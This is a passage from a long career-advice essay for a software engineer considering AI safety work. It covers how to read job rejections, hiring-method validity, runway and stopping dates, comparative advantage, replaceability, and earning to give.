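Even then, the engineer has only halved their original estimate. It would take 11 independent rejections to bring it below 5%.

An acceptance is stronger evidence when the programme rejects more of the applicants who are below the bar. If it accepted 5% of those applicants, an acceptance would raise the estimate to only 43%. A place on a course that takes most applicants is therefore weak evidence, even if the engineer learns a lot there.

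Rejections are rarely independent. If all five programmes use the same reviewers, or all discard applications without a research publication, the engineer may learn most of what the five rejections can show from the first one. In the extreme case, where the programmes always reach the same decision, the estimate is still 18% after the fifth rejection. Five applications to similar research fellowships with the same CV are probably closer to this case than to independence. The engineer would learn more by applying to one fellowship, one infrastructure job and one security job, with a rewritten application for each.

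The stage at which an employer rejects someone is worth recording, because it can matter more than the number of rejections. Suppose half of the applicants above the bar reach the programme's final interview, but only 5% of those below it do. Of the 1,000 applicants, 100 above the bar and 40 below it get that far. The programme accepts 30 and eight of them, as before, so it rejects 70 people above the bar and 32 below it after the interview. Someone rejected at that stage should raise their estimate that they are above the bar from 20% to 69%, while someone rejected earlier should lower it to about 12%.

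Specific feedback can be even better, because it may identify something the engineer can change. For example, if an employer wanted someone who had run experiments on several machines at once, the engineer could spend the next two months on a project that involves doing so. A generic reply such as "We had many strong applicants" doesn't help in this way, even if it is true.

These estimates can also help the engineer decide when to stop applying and build skills instead. If each application takes ten hours and initially has a 3.8% overall chance of success, the engineer can expect to spend about 260 hours per acceptance. After five independent rejections, the chance falls to 2.5% and the expected time rises to about 400 hours. Spending 200 hours on fixing a weakness might then help more than another 20 applications. These percentages are invented, and no programme publishes its acceptance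 rates for people above and below the bar, so the engineer can try several values and see whether the decision changes.

### How well hiring methods predict performance

The example assumes a fixed bar that employers detect imperfectly. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how imperfectly. It reanalyses decades of studies that compared applicants' or employees' scores with their performance at work, and reports correlations, where 0 means that a hiring method predicts nothing about performance and 1 means that it predicts performance perfectly.

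| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview, with the same questions and scoring for everyone | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

Most of these are lower than earlier estimates. The figure for general mental ability had been 0.51. The difference comes mainly from a change to a statistical correction. Researchers can usually measure performance only for people who got the job. Those people often have similar test scores, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Researchers had earlier adjusted for this by raising the correlations, but Sackett and colleagues argued that the adjustment had been much too large, especially in studies that tested existing employees.

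Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that leaving the correction out of such studies wasn't justified either. If they are right, the new figures are too low. Sackett and colleagues defended their approach. The two sides disagree about how accurately hiring methods predict, but neither claims that the predictions are close to perfect.

With a correlation of 0.42, an employer who accepts only a few people can still make many mistakes. If structured interview scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who hires only the top-scoring tenth of applicants would turn away about 72% of those who would have been in the best tenth of performers. With a correlation of 0.6, higher than any in the table, the employer would still turn away about 61% of them.

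These studies cover ordinary jobs, and nobody appears to have run similar ones for AI safety. A programme that asks for several hours of relevant work might predict job performance better than the average work sample does. A reviewer who spends a few minutes on each CV probably predicts it less well. Years of experience predict so little that failing a screen based on them is little reason for an engineer to be discouraged.

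Work trials and fellowships last longer and resemble the job more closely, so a bad result there deserves more weight. Even so, a three-month project can fail because the idea was wrong or the mentor was too busy. The engineer could ask which kinds of work the mentor would and wouldn't recommend them for. A mentor might doubt the engineer's choice of research questions but still want to hire them to run the experiments.

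### How three people moved

Ziegler's six weeks of study is probably the best-known example of a quick move. The 80,000 Hours career guide describes him as fresh out of college at the time, but he told Wiblin and Harris that he had already started a machine learning doctorate at Stanford. Stanford had admitted him despite his having almost no experience of the subject. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do, lacked his own ideas for useful safety research, and was dealing with a health scare that turned out to be a false alarm.

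He then took a couple of months off to think. He helped a little with a project at a research centre in Berkeley and decided he liked building things enough to apply for research engineering jobs. He did the six weeks of preparation after that.

Ziegler and his housemate read 20 to 30 papers from a list of about 50 important ones on deep reinforcement learning. According to 80,000 Hours, they spent about an hour and a half reading each paper and half an hour discussing it. That adds up to about 60 hours at most, so they spent most of the six weeks programming. They implemented a handful of algorithms, taking two to ten days on each, and tested each one on an easy problem before moving to harder ones such as Atari games. On some days Ziegler programmed for 12 hours.

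OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, both offered him jobs. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematical basics. The method was good because he practised the skills he would need in the interviews and at work. But he also had a computer science degree from MIT, undergraduate research on proving that a file system would never lose data, advice from Dario Amodei, who led the team he joined, and enough money to go without a job. The backend engineer might use the same method and still need much longer.

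Bilal Chughtai's move took longer. He studied mathematics at Cambridge from 2017 to 2021, taking mostly theoretical physics courses in his last two years, and worked as a software intern during that time. After leaving his cosmology doctorate, he took a programming job, probably the post as a scientific software engineer at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, that he lists on an old personal website.

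He also appears to have worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, before he joined Google DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Apollo as his employer. If so, the route from graduation to DeepMind probably took more than three years. 80,000 Hours says that it was still faster than a doctorate would have been, and that he later applied for doctorates again, this time in machine learning. Chughtai had an income while he found out whether he liked machine learning, and each of the fellowships that followed gave him another chance to stop.

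The third person finished a software engineering degree in the summer of 2023 and left the job that went with it. They expected to need several years to become useful. They volunteered at an AI safety centre and worked to gain experience employers would recognise. They ignored a posting for a job running an international AI policy event because it was an internship for students and asked for event experience. In December, the centre's director, who knew their work and that they were available, contacted them personally about it. They got the job about three months after quitting.

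The work was mostly operations, and they used their knowledge of AI safety mainly to plan the programme and decide whom to invite. They found it the hardest job they had ever done. Afterwards they wished they had insisted on a fixed amount of weekly mentoring before accepting. By early 2025 the events were over, and they were taking a break and looking for another project. They moved quickly, but into temporary work that used little of their engineering training, so their experience isn't much of a guide to how fast someone can become a research engineer.

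Published cases like these are mostly successes. People who spent a year trying and went back to their old job have less reason to write about it, and careers organisations have less reason to interview them. Wiblin raised this problem in the interview and said people should look at what happened to everyone who tried the same approach. Olsson stressed that she had been lucky. She had contacted someone she knew slightly at OpenAI just when it needed software engineers, and moved to San Francisco before she had a firm offer. She said OpenAI wouldn't have been hiring rapidly if she had left her doctorate in another year.

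Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also thinks he was lucky, according to 80,000 Hours. He did independent research and published a well-received paper before joining the company, but he doesn't recommend this route for everyone. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, the host said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years and that seven of them (about 14%) were now at frontier AI companies. Several others had important jobs in government or regulation. The interview excerpt doesn't cover the rest, so these numbers can't show how many failed, but they do suggest that a job like Chughtai's is unusual even among people with an excellent mentor.

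### Three months or a year

An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken to hundreds of people interested in AI risk thinks people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months if they are efficient and driven. A research engineer who works remotely from New Zealand tells people to expect learning and job hunting to take about a year.

The adviser and the research engineer may be describing different jobs. The adviser includes policy, operations and other work that requires little technical retraining, while the research engineer is advising people on becoming one. The adviser also reports that almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed the same basic steps, but that doesn't show how many people followed the steps and found no work. The research engineer's estimate is no better supported, and one person's experience in Christchurch may not apply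 to somebody in San Francisco.

The engineer's likely schedule somewhat supports the longer estimate. Studying machine learning for at least 200 hours takes at least five weeks full time, which leaves at most eight of the 13 weeks in three months. One successful applicant mentioned earlier needed five months to get through interviews and tests, and many fellowships open only once or twice a year. Three months is enough if the first serious application works and the employer moves quickly. A year leaves time for a rejection, some practice and another round. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 3 to 12 months just for learning a new skill that employers can verify.

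An engineer who wants an infrastructure or security job may need no retraining and can apply while still employed. Retraining for a research engineering job might take only three months, but it seems wise to plan for a year.

### Runway and a stopping date

The backend engineer's savings of $36,000 would last a year. They shouldn't spend all of it on the attempt, because they may also need time to find an ordinary job afterwards. If they expect that to take four months, they have eight months for the attempt:

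$36,000 / $3,000 − 4 = 8.

If the engineer resigns at the end of December, they should stop the attempt on 31 August and start applying to industry the next day, with four months of expenses left. That covers a three-month move with a month to spare. A one-year attempt with the same reserve would need 16 months of expenses.

| Change | Runway | Time for the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months |
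| Save another $12,000 first | 16 months | 12 months |
| Cut spending to $2,250 a month | 16 months | 12 months |
| Earn $1,000 a month from part-time work | 18 months | 14 months |

The engineer may have to pay for things that are easy to forget, such as health insurance, renting chips for experiments, and travel to the cities where most of the jobs are. A $3,000 trip shortens the attempt by a month. Coefficient Giving offers grants for career changes, but it is risky to resign counting on one.

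Suppose the engineer needs two months of preparation and then has a 10% chance of finding a safety job in each later month. Their chance of finding one within eight months is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), and within a year it is 65%. If they prepared in the evenings for two months before resigning, they could search for all eight months on the same savings, and their chance would rise to 57%. The 10% is invented, but preparing before quitting helps regardless of the exact number.

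A stopping date is easier to keep if the engineer sets earlier checks. They might aim to finish one project and have someone in the field criticise it by the end of the third month, and to reach a final interview or work trial by the end of the fifth. If they have done neither, they could apply for a different kind of safety job or start looking for industry jobs early.

The engineer could reasonably extend the deadline for something specific, such as a final interview that is already scheduled. A general feeling that things are about to improve isn't enough, because they will probably feel that way most months. Before resigning, they should write down the deadline and the acceptable exceptions, and tell someone who will remind them.

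### Going back to industry

Returning to a job or degree is easiest for someone who hasn't fully left it. Ziegler was on leave from Stanford, so he could try something else without giving up his place. Olsson's university was less flexible, and she stayed in her doctorate for a third year when she would have preferred to leave after two. An engineer could ask for three months of unpaid leave, or a four-day week, before resigning. The worst likely result is a refusal, although the employer would also learn from the request that the engineer is thinking of leaving.

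Without a leave of absence, the engineer has to find a new job in a harder market than Ziegler would have faced in 2018. Firms have been hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, and the engineer may be competing with people who are still employed. Four months may be too little to reserve for the search. The engineer could check by applying for one or two ordinary jobs before resigning and by asking recent job seekers with similar experience how long their searches took. If the search is likely to take six months, that leaves six months for the attempt instead of eight.

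A failed eight-month attempt would cost the engineer $24,000 in savings. If they had been earning $120,000 a year, they would also have given up $80,000 in pre-tax salary. They might have gained some machine learning skills, several finished projects and a much better idea of what safety organisations want. Some companies would value the skills, but probably not enough for the engineer to recover the money quickly. Public code, a plain explanation of the employment gap and a reference from a former manager would help them find another job.

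The engineer should consider why they were rejected when choosing their next industry job. If safety employers mostly wanted experience with large distributed systems, a job running a training cluster would be better preparation than a return to the old payments team. If the engineer was repeatedly rejected for being unable to design experiments, they should look for machine learning work that involves running experiments. The 80,000 Hours adviser also suggests an intermediate job of about a year for people who aren't getting offers. With a salary again, the engineer can rebuild their savings and apply to safety organisations without resigning until they have an offer.

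## How comparative advantage and competition should affect the choice

An engineer who has passed a few work tests knows roughly how good they would be at a job. They also need to know who else could do it, because safety organisations have few posts. If a research team would otherwise hire someone nearly as capable, the engineer may do more good in a post that suits them slightly less.

"Do what you're best at" can mean several things. Someone has an absolute advantage in a job if they would do it better than another person. Their personal fit is how well they would do the job over the long run, compared with everyone else likely to take it. Their single-player advantage is in the job where they would have the most impact if nobody else adjusted to their choice. Their comparative advantage is in the job where they add the most once we account for how others fill the remaining jobs.

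### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* separates these ideas with a 2018 example in which two people could each do research or outreach, with the results measured in units of impact.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Carlie has an absolute advantage in both jobs. If outreach has room for both of them, both should do it, for a total impact of 11. Each takes the job in which they have more impact, so comparative advantage doesn't affect the choice.

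With diminishing returns, each extra person in a job adds less than the one before. In the simplest version, each job needs one person and a second adds nothing. Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produce 7 + 1 = 8, while the reverse produces 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, his comparative advantage, even though Carlie is better at it and his single-player advantage is outreach. He would also have chosen the wrong job if he had gone by personal fit, since he is 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach and only 50% as productive in research.

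When each person fills one whole post and the results add up, the choice should depend on differences. Carlie would lose 5 units by moving to research and Dave would lose only 3, so Dave should do the research. Economics textbooks usually compare ratios, which suit people who can divide their time and trade what they make. By that measure Carlie should do the research, because Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4.

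However, if outreach achieves nothing without research to talk about, multiplying the two scores might be more realistic than adding them. Putting Carlie in outreach and Dave in research then gives 7 × 1 = 7, while swapping them gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the answer changes. The article's appendix reports that its answer stays the same under multiplication, but there Dave scores 3 in outreach instead of 4. An engineer shouldn't choose a career based on scores this close.

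### One research post and one infrastructure post

Asha and Ben are engineers who could each fill either of two posts at a small safety organisation.

| Person | Research | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 9 | 8 |
| Ben | 7 | 3 |

Asha should take the infrastructure post, even though she is better than Ben at both jobs and better at research than at infrastructure. With Ben in research, they produce 8 + 7 = 15, compared with 9 + 3 = 12 if they swap. Asha leads Ben by 2 units in research and 5 in infrastructure, so the pair gains more from having her in infrastructure. This conclusion is also more secure than the one in Dave's case, because multiplying the results instead of adding them favours the same arrangement (56 against 27).

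Asha's best choice depends on what Ben does. If he insists on infrastructure, she would add nothing by competing for the same post, so she should do research. If he stays in industry, one of the posts will be empty whatever she does, so she should still do research, where she produces 9 instead of the 8 she would produce in infrastructure.

Asha can ask Ben what he wants, but few people know who else is considering the same two jobs. Todd and a friend called Matt did know in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when each could either run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though his single-player advantage may have been in earning.

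### When comparative advantage matters

The article gives three conditions under which comparative advantage is likely to differ from single-player advantage. The first is that jobs have diminishing returns or are complementary, meaning that good work in one makes the other more valuable, as with running experiments and maintaining the computing cluster they depend on.

People also have to respond to each other's choices. They need to hear which jobs lack good candidates, be willing to take those jobs, and roughly agree on what is useful. An engineer who thinks frontier AI companies do more harm than good won't take an infrastructure job at one, even if the company badly needs someone.

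Finally, comparative advantage should affect the choice only if the skills people have don't match the skills the field needs. Suppose half the jobs are in research and half in infrastructure. If half the people suit each kind, everyone can do the work that suits them. If 70% suit research, some of the surplus 20% should probably work in infrastructure instead.

AI safety meets the first condition best in small organisations. A non-profit with ten staff may need exactly one infrastructure engineer, but at a company hiring 50 of them, each hire barely changes the value of the next. For this reason, 80,000 Hours suspects that comparative advantage matters more in small groups than in large populations. The third condition also seems to hold, since fellowships mostly train researchers while employers struggle to fill posts in security, operations and management.

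The second condition is the weakest. In an ordinary market, wages rise where workers are scarce, and the higher pay attracts people. Salaries in AI safety don't track impact closely enough to guide people this way, so they have to rely on job adverts, surveys and conversations to learn where they are needed.

80,000 Hours therefore suggests ranking jobs by single-player advantage first, then adjusting the ranking if there is good evidence about other people. It calls the adjustment relative fit, which is how good someone would be at a job compared with other members of their community. Its very rough formula multiplies the sum of personal fit and relative fit by the sum of the job's impact and the career capital it offers. The formula is too rough to calculate with, but it shows that personal fit still matters, since someone who does a job well is more likely to stay in it and build a reputation.

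### Replaceability and the person displaced

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a person did not take the job. 80,000 Hours used to explain it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would have performed many of them, so the first surgeon's impact is fewer than 100 lives saved.

Some readers took this much too far and concluded that a job at a good non-profit had almost no impact, or that a harmful job was acceptable because somebody else would do the harm anyway. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd objected to both conclusions because half of a large benefit or harm is still large. He apologised for the organisation's sometimes misleadingly simple account, which he feared had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including at 80,000 Hours.

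The simple account also leaves out what the other candidate does next. Suppose an engineer would do work worth 10 in a post, and the next candidate would do work worth 8. The engineer seems to add only 2. But if the displaced candidate then does work worth 5 that would otherwise go undone, the gain is

(10 − 8) + 5 = 7.

The engineer still has to subtract the value of what they would otherwise have done. If that is worth 4, taking the job adds 3 overall. If it is worth 8, they should decline, because taking the job would make things worse by 1.

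The engineer's move can lead more than one other person to change jobs. Suppose the displaced candidate takes a second job and produces 5, where somebody else would have produced 4, and that person moves to work worth 3 that nobody else would have done. The gain before subtracting the engineer's alternative is then 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Each replacement adds the difference between what the two people would produce in the job, and the final move adds the full value of the new work.

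If the displaced candidate goes back to a commercial job with no social value, the gain falls from 7 to 2. If they take a job that does 3 units of harm, it falls to 2 − 3 = −1. An engineer who thinks the candidate has an even chance of finding the useful work, and will otherwise do neither good nor harm, should estimate the gain as 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5.

In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Koehler imagines a world with only 100 good opportunities, where whoever takes the hundredth displaces someone who has no other good opportunity. Todd agrees that people would then be more replaceable. He adds that the displaced person could still donate part of an ordinary salary, though that might do much less good than the job.

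How much the engineer adds therefore depends heavily on which of the field's shortages the employer faces. If too few applicants meet its hiring bar, the post may stay empty if the engineer declines, in which case accepting it adds the full 10. Todd describes fast-growing organisations that hire anyone above a threshold, where a recruit may displace nobody for years. If the employer is short of supervisors, it has already had to reject good people, and the candidate the engineer displaces may join them, which leaves a gain of about 2. Todd compares this kind of case to British barristers, whose numbers he believes are fixed, so that many more people want the work than can have it.

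In ordinary labour markets, when more people are willing to become doctors, hospitals can pay slightly less and hire slightly more, so each new doctor adds between zero and one doctor to the total. Todd guesses that this partial replaceability roughly halves a person's impact on average. Koehler calls the figure "suspiciously convenient" and thinks replaceability matters less than the quality of the organisation and personal fit, which can easily change someone's impact by more than a factor of two. That is reasonable for an engineer comparing a safety job with ordinary backend work, but less so for one comparing two safety jobs at similar organisations, where replaceability might be the main difference.

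The advice is also getting old, as 80,000 Hours lists nothing after that 2020 episode on the page that collects all its writing about replaceability. Since then, fellowships have grown so much that far more people may be waiting for each supervised research post, and it has become harder to defend the assumption that a candidate displaced from one of those posts will find other good work.

### What hundreds of applicants mean

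In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) reports applying for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism. Each attracted hundreds of candidates, one of them more than 1,200. This much competition reduces an engineer's chance of an offer, but it reduces the value of being hired only if the next-best candidate is nearly as good.

Someone better than 98% of applicants has an 83% chance of being the best of ten (0.98⁹), but only a 14% chance of being the best of 100 (0.98⁹⁹) and almost no chance of being the best of 1,000. The real odds are less extreme, because employers make mistakes and many applications aren't serious. One person who replied to Ball guessed that at least 800 of the 1,200 applicants had no chance.

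The gap between the best and second-best applicants depends on how widely people's productivity varies. In 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Rob Wiblin simulated applicant pools of different sizes. When productivity followed a bell curve, as height roughly does, the gap shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grew, so losing the first choice was only a modest setback.

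He also tried a skewed distribution, more like income, in which a few people produce far more than the rest. When an extra standard deviation of ability raised output by more than about half, the gap grew with the number of applicants, because a larger pool was more likely to include someone exceptional. More competition therefore made the top candidate harder to replace.

Wiblin wasn't sure which distribution describes real jobs. He had seen evidence that output follows a bell curve even in complex work such as medicine, though he suspected that research is more skewed. People who would be terrible at a job rarely apply, and overqualified people look for more senior roles, so the real gap may be smaller than in his model.

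The number of people an employer hires also matters. In the skewed model, the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the difference between the first and second. An engineer who narrowly becomes one of ten recruits at a large company is probably much easier to replace than the one engineer a small non-profit hires.

All of this assumes that employers rank applicants correctly. Sackett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between structured interview scores and job performance, which allows a rough correction. If both follow bell curves and the top two candidates' scores are 0.3 standard deviations apart, their expected performance differs by only 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.13 standard deviations. The second candidate would have about a 46% chance of outperforming the first. Even if each standard deviation doubled a person's output, the first would be only about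 9% more productive on average.

Employers report much larger gaps. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked leaders how much more their first-choice hire was worth to them than their second choice. The median answer was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff, according to figures quoted in reply to Ball. Another commenter calculated that this was about a third of the hire's total value. If so, an employer should value its first choice working two thirds of the time about as much as its second choice working full time.

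The same commenter gave good reasons to lower the estimate. The leaders had probably seen their first choice at work but could only imagine how the second would perform. They may also have overestimated how often they would pick the same person again with different test questions. Even the SAT, an American university entrance exam that is far more reliable than most hiring processes, can't identify the single best student in a large group. The survey was also small.

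An engineer who gets a junior job is therefore probably somewhat better than the next candidate, but rarely much better. A figure of one third looks too high for most junior jobs. It may be reasonable for senior jobs, because fewer people can do them and a bad manager affects a whole team.

The engineer can still reasonably apply when stronger candidates seem likely. One recruiter hears about once a week from somebody who won't apply because better people probably will, but that person is guessing about a pool that only the employer can see. Applying lets the employer compare the candidates, and the applicant can still decline an offer if the next candidate turns out to be just as good.

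### Questions for a hiring manager

An engineer who reaches a late interview or receives an offer can ask about replaceability directly. The questions below are adapted from 80,000 Hours, except the first, which comes from its 2015 article.

| Question | What the answer helps with | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do if I declined? | Whether the post would stay empty | Plans change once the candidate has gone |
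| How much more would I achieve than the next candidate? | The first link in the chain | The manager relies on the same imperfect interviews |
| What yearly donation would you value as much as hiring me? | Comparing two employers | A rich employer may name a higher figure because it needs money less |
| What would the other finalists do instead? | Whether the chain continues | The manager may not know or be free to say |

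Suppose organisation A values the engineer at $150,000 a year and its next-best candidate at $140,000. Organisation B values the engineer at $110,000 and its next-best candidate at $60,000. If a dollar does equal good at both, the engineer adds $10,000 a year at A and $50,000 at B, so B looks better even though A values the engineer more highly.

The other candidates' plans can reverse this. If turned down, A's runner-up might do other useful work worth $70,000, while B's might go back to an ordinary company. In that case, the engineer adds $80,000 by joining A and still only $50,000 by joining B. The last question in the table can therefore matter most, and it is also the one managers are least able to answer.

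Managers also have a reason to flatter someone they want to hire, so the engineer could ask about past events as well, such as how long the job has been open and whether the organisation has advertised it before. In the discussion of Ball's post, someone who runs a job board for animal advocacy reported on about 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024. Employers had readvertised 18% of the roughly 380 that the board counted as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the others. A job that has already failed to attract the right person is much more likely to stay empty if the engineer turns it down. Nobody appears to have published similar figures for AI safety.

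### Where the comparison goes wrong

It is often unclear whom to compare yourself with. 80,000 Hours had the impression that software engineers were relatively common among effective altruists, so an engineer's skills may look ordinary inside that community but rare outside it. Many people compare themselves with their friends, which is worse, because someone who shares a flat with two excellent infrastructure engineers may wrongly decide that the field has plenty of them.

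It is most useful for applicants to compare themselves with the people who would take the job. For a general software post at a frontier AI company, that includes much of the technology industry. A small organisation that insists on commitment to its mission may have far fewer candidates. Unusual combinations of skills can also help. Greg Lewis, a doctor, decided he could do more good in other work than by treating patients, and moved towards research on biological risks, partly because few other researchers had medical training. An engineer who has worked on fraud detection or medical devices may have a similar advantage in some safety jobs.

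People also know very little about each other's options. One hiring manager thinks the theory of comparative advantage misleads applicants more often than it helps them. The manager describes candidates who say they should stay in their jobs and leave safety work to others because nobody is better at maintaining their employer's obscure database. That is an absolute advantage in a job that may hardly matter. The world might benefit more if they worked at a safety organisation, even as average engineers.

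Applying for jobs and entering contests can give people some information about how they compare with others. A software engineer in effective altruism thought they were better at programming than writing, but they had little luck with engineering applications and kept winning small prizes in writing contests. They began to wonder whether the community already had plenty of strong engineers and needed people who could explain technical research. A few prizes are weak evidence, but the judges had seen the other entries.

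A shortage can also end before someone finishes training to fill it. Suppose Asha takes the infrastructure post because Ben is so weak at it. Two years later Dana joins the field, who would produce 8 in infrastructure and 2 in research. The best arrangement is now Asha in research and Dana in infrastructure, for a total of 17. But if Asha can no longer move back to research, the highest possible total is still 15.

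Asha's choice gained 3 units a year for two years and now loses 2 a year, so it breaks even after five years and is worse over any longer period. These figures don't include the third person's work elsewhere. If Asha expects people like Dana to arrive soon, she should prefer an infrastructure job that keeps her close to the research, such as one where she runs some of the experiments.

80,000 Hours suggests thinking about what the effective altruism community will look like in several years. As it grows, it will probably become more like the general population, which favours skills that are rare everywhere over those that are rare only among current members. It is difficult to predict which skills will be scarce, and effective altruists have at different times believed they were short of donors, web developers, AI strategy researchers and operations staff.

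The last problem is that Asha may dislike infrastructure. Her output there would have to fall from 8 to below 5 before the arrangement became worse than having her do research, so mild boredom isn't a good enough reason to refuse. The greater danger is that she leaves early. Suppose both engineers would otherwise stay for five years, but Asha can stand infrastructure for only three before quitting the field, and nobody replaces her. Putting her on infrastructure then produces 3 × 15 + 2 × 7 = 59 units, while putting her on research produces 5 × 12 = 60. An engineer who suspects they would be looking for another job within a year or two should probably take the work they like.

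### The case for field-building and management

In 2024, one person with a technical research background almost turned down an offer to help run a university AI safety group. Within about a year, they were managing the hiring, staff and programmes of a research organisation with a budget in the millions. They think the move was at least ten times as good as what they would otherwise have done, and argue that more aspiring researchers should consider field-building, research management and running programmes.

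They argue that far fewer people apply to manage a research fellowship than to take part in one. Technical knowledge is also rarer among applicants for the management role, so an engineer who can follow the research may stand out more there than among other engineers. They also expect AI to automate management more slowly than research engineering.

This is one person's favourable judgement of their own career, and they now hire for such jobs. Two readers asked how competitive these jobs are, but neither got any figures. Field-building jobs can be competitive too, so an engineer shouldn't assume that an unfashionable job is easy to get. How much the engineer adds by taking a job depends on how good the next candidate would be. Suppose the engineer would produce 6 units of value in research engineering, where the next candidate would produce 5.5, and 5 units in programme management, where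 the next candidate would produce 3. The engineer would add 0.5 units in the first job and 2 in the second, before counting what the displaced candidates would do instead.

Management has another advantage when employers are short of supervisors. A junior recruit may displace another good candidate, but in the earlier model a capable new supervisor lets an employer hire three juniors it would otherwise have turned away. If each junior does work worth 5, the supervisor makes 15 units of work possible, minus the value of whatever the juniors would have done otherwise.

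Three years of backend work don't prepare someone to supervise research. An engineer with that background is more likely to be useful leading a small infrastructure team, or running the technical side of a fellowship that needs computing resources, working software and someone who can tell when a fellow is stuck. To practise managing, they could first supervise an intern at their current company or run an evening course for newcomers to AI safety. They could also add one management or field-building post to their next round of applications.

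## What an engineer can do by staying in industry or joining an AI company

An engineer who would mostly displace an equally good candidate in a safety job can still help in other ways. They can keep their current job and donate part of their salary or volunteer in their spare time. They could also join a frontier AI company, which is the most disputed of these options.

### What the jobs pay and what a donation buys

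Moving into safety work doesn't always mean a pay cut. METR, a non-profit, offers salaries close to Anthropic's. The table uses three of METR's 2026 job adverts (*Member of Technical Staff, Research*, *Member of Technical Staff* and *Platform Engineer, Application Security*) and Anthropic's 2026 advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. It also includes the US government job mentioned at the start.

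| Job | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence specialist, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $121,785 to $187,093 |
| Research staff, METR | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| Technical staff, METR | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| Platform engineer for security, METR | $328,000 to $579,000 |
| Alignment research engineer, Anthropic | $350,000 to $500,000, plus equity |

An older advert from METR, still online in April 2025, offered $158,000 to $276,000. It doesn't show whether someone with three years of experience would get the job, or where in the range they would start. Funders have encouraged non-profits to pay more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes giving strong organisations bigger budgets so they can compete for staff. Many smaller non-profits probably still pay much less than METR.

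Pay at technology firms also varies widely. In 2022, 80,000 Hours reported that new engineers at Google started at about $180,000, including stock and bonuses, and that successful engineers at top companies could earn over $500,000 after a few years.

The backend engineer earns $120,000 and spends $36,000 a year on living expenses. If they pay another $34,000 in tax, they have $50,000 left to save or give away. A METR researcher on $350,000, the middle of the advertised range, might cost $455,000 a year once benefits, employer taxes and office space add 30%.

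| Donor | Yearly donation | Share of one researcher's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backend engineer giving 5% of salary | $6,000 | 1% |
| Giving 10% | $12,000 | 3% |
| Giving 20% | $24,000 | 5% |
| Giving 20%, with $10,000 matched by the employer | $34,000 | 7% |
| Engineer on $500,000 giving half | $250,000 | 55% |

If the backend engineer donated 20% of their income, they would pay for about 19 days of the researcher's year. That is already generous. One forum commenter recalled from a survey that the median effective altruist who is earning to give donates about 5%.

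The same $24,000 achieves much more if it supports someone at the start of a career. It would cover eight months of living expenses for another engineer retraining on $3,000 a month. The donor would have to choose that person well, but may know a former colleague's abilities better than any foundation does.

If METR hired the backend engineer at $286,000, the engineer could donate the same $24,000 and still be much better off than in their current job. Earning to give makes more sense for people who earn far more in industry than a safety organisation would pay them, or who can't get a safety job. A senior Google engineer guessed from intuition that someone like them who left for two years and then returned would lose about $2 million over their lifetime, through lost equity and slower promotion. Someone facing a loss close to that could stay in industry and fund several years of another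 person's work.

### Thirty Carlies and thirty Daves

80,000 Hours uses a larger version of its Carlie and Dave example to show how donors and direct workers depend on each other. A community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each can work directly on a problem or earn money to pay those who do, and every direct worker costs $2.

| Type of person | Value of their direct work | Amount they could donate |
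|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all the Daves earn to give, they raise $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work and produce 90 units of value. If 20 Carlies earned to give instead, they would raise $80, which would pay for the other ten Carlies and all 30 Daves to do direct work and produce 60 units. The first arrangement is better, even though each Carlie could donate twice as much as a Dave.

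A person who does direct work costs the community their pay plus the donation they would otherwise have made. This is $2 + $4 = $6 for a Carlie and $2 + $2 = $4 for a Dave. A Carlie therefore produces half a unit for each dollar the community gives up, and a Dave produces a quarter of a unit.

This result holds only if the gap in talent is larger than the gap in these costs. If a Carlie's direct work were worth only 1.5 units, both arrangements would produce 45. Below that, it would be better for most of the Carlies to earn to give. A high salary therefore doesn't show that someone should earn to give, because their advantage over others may be even larger in direct work. 80,000 Hours knew of people in direct work who could have donated over $500,000 a year. It also called earning to give a great alternative for people who had struggled to find direct work.

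In the model, one Dave can pay for one Carlie. At the salaries above, paying for one METR researcher would take 19 backend engineers giving $24,000 each. Few communities could spare that many good engineers for each researcher, so a field with these salaries has to rely on very rich donors.

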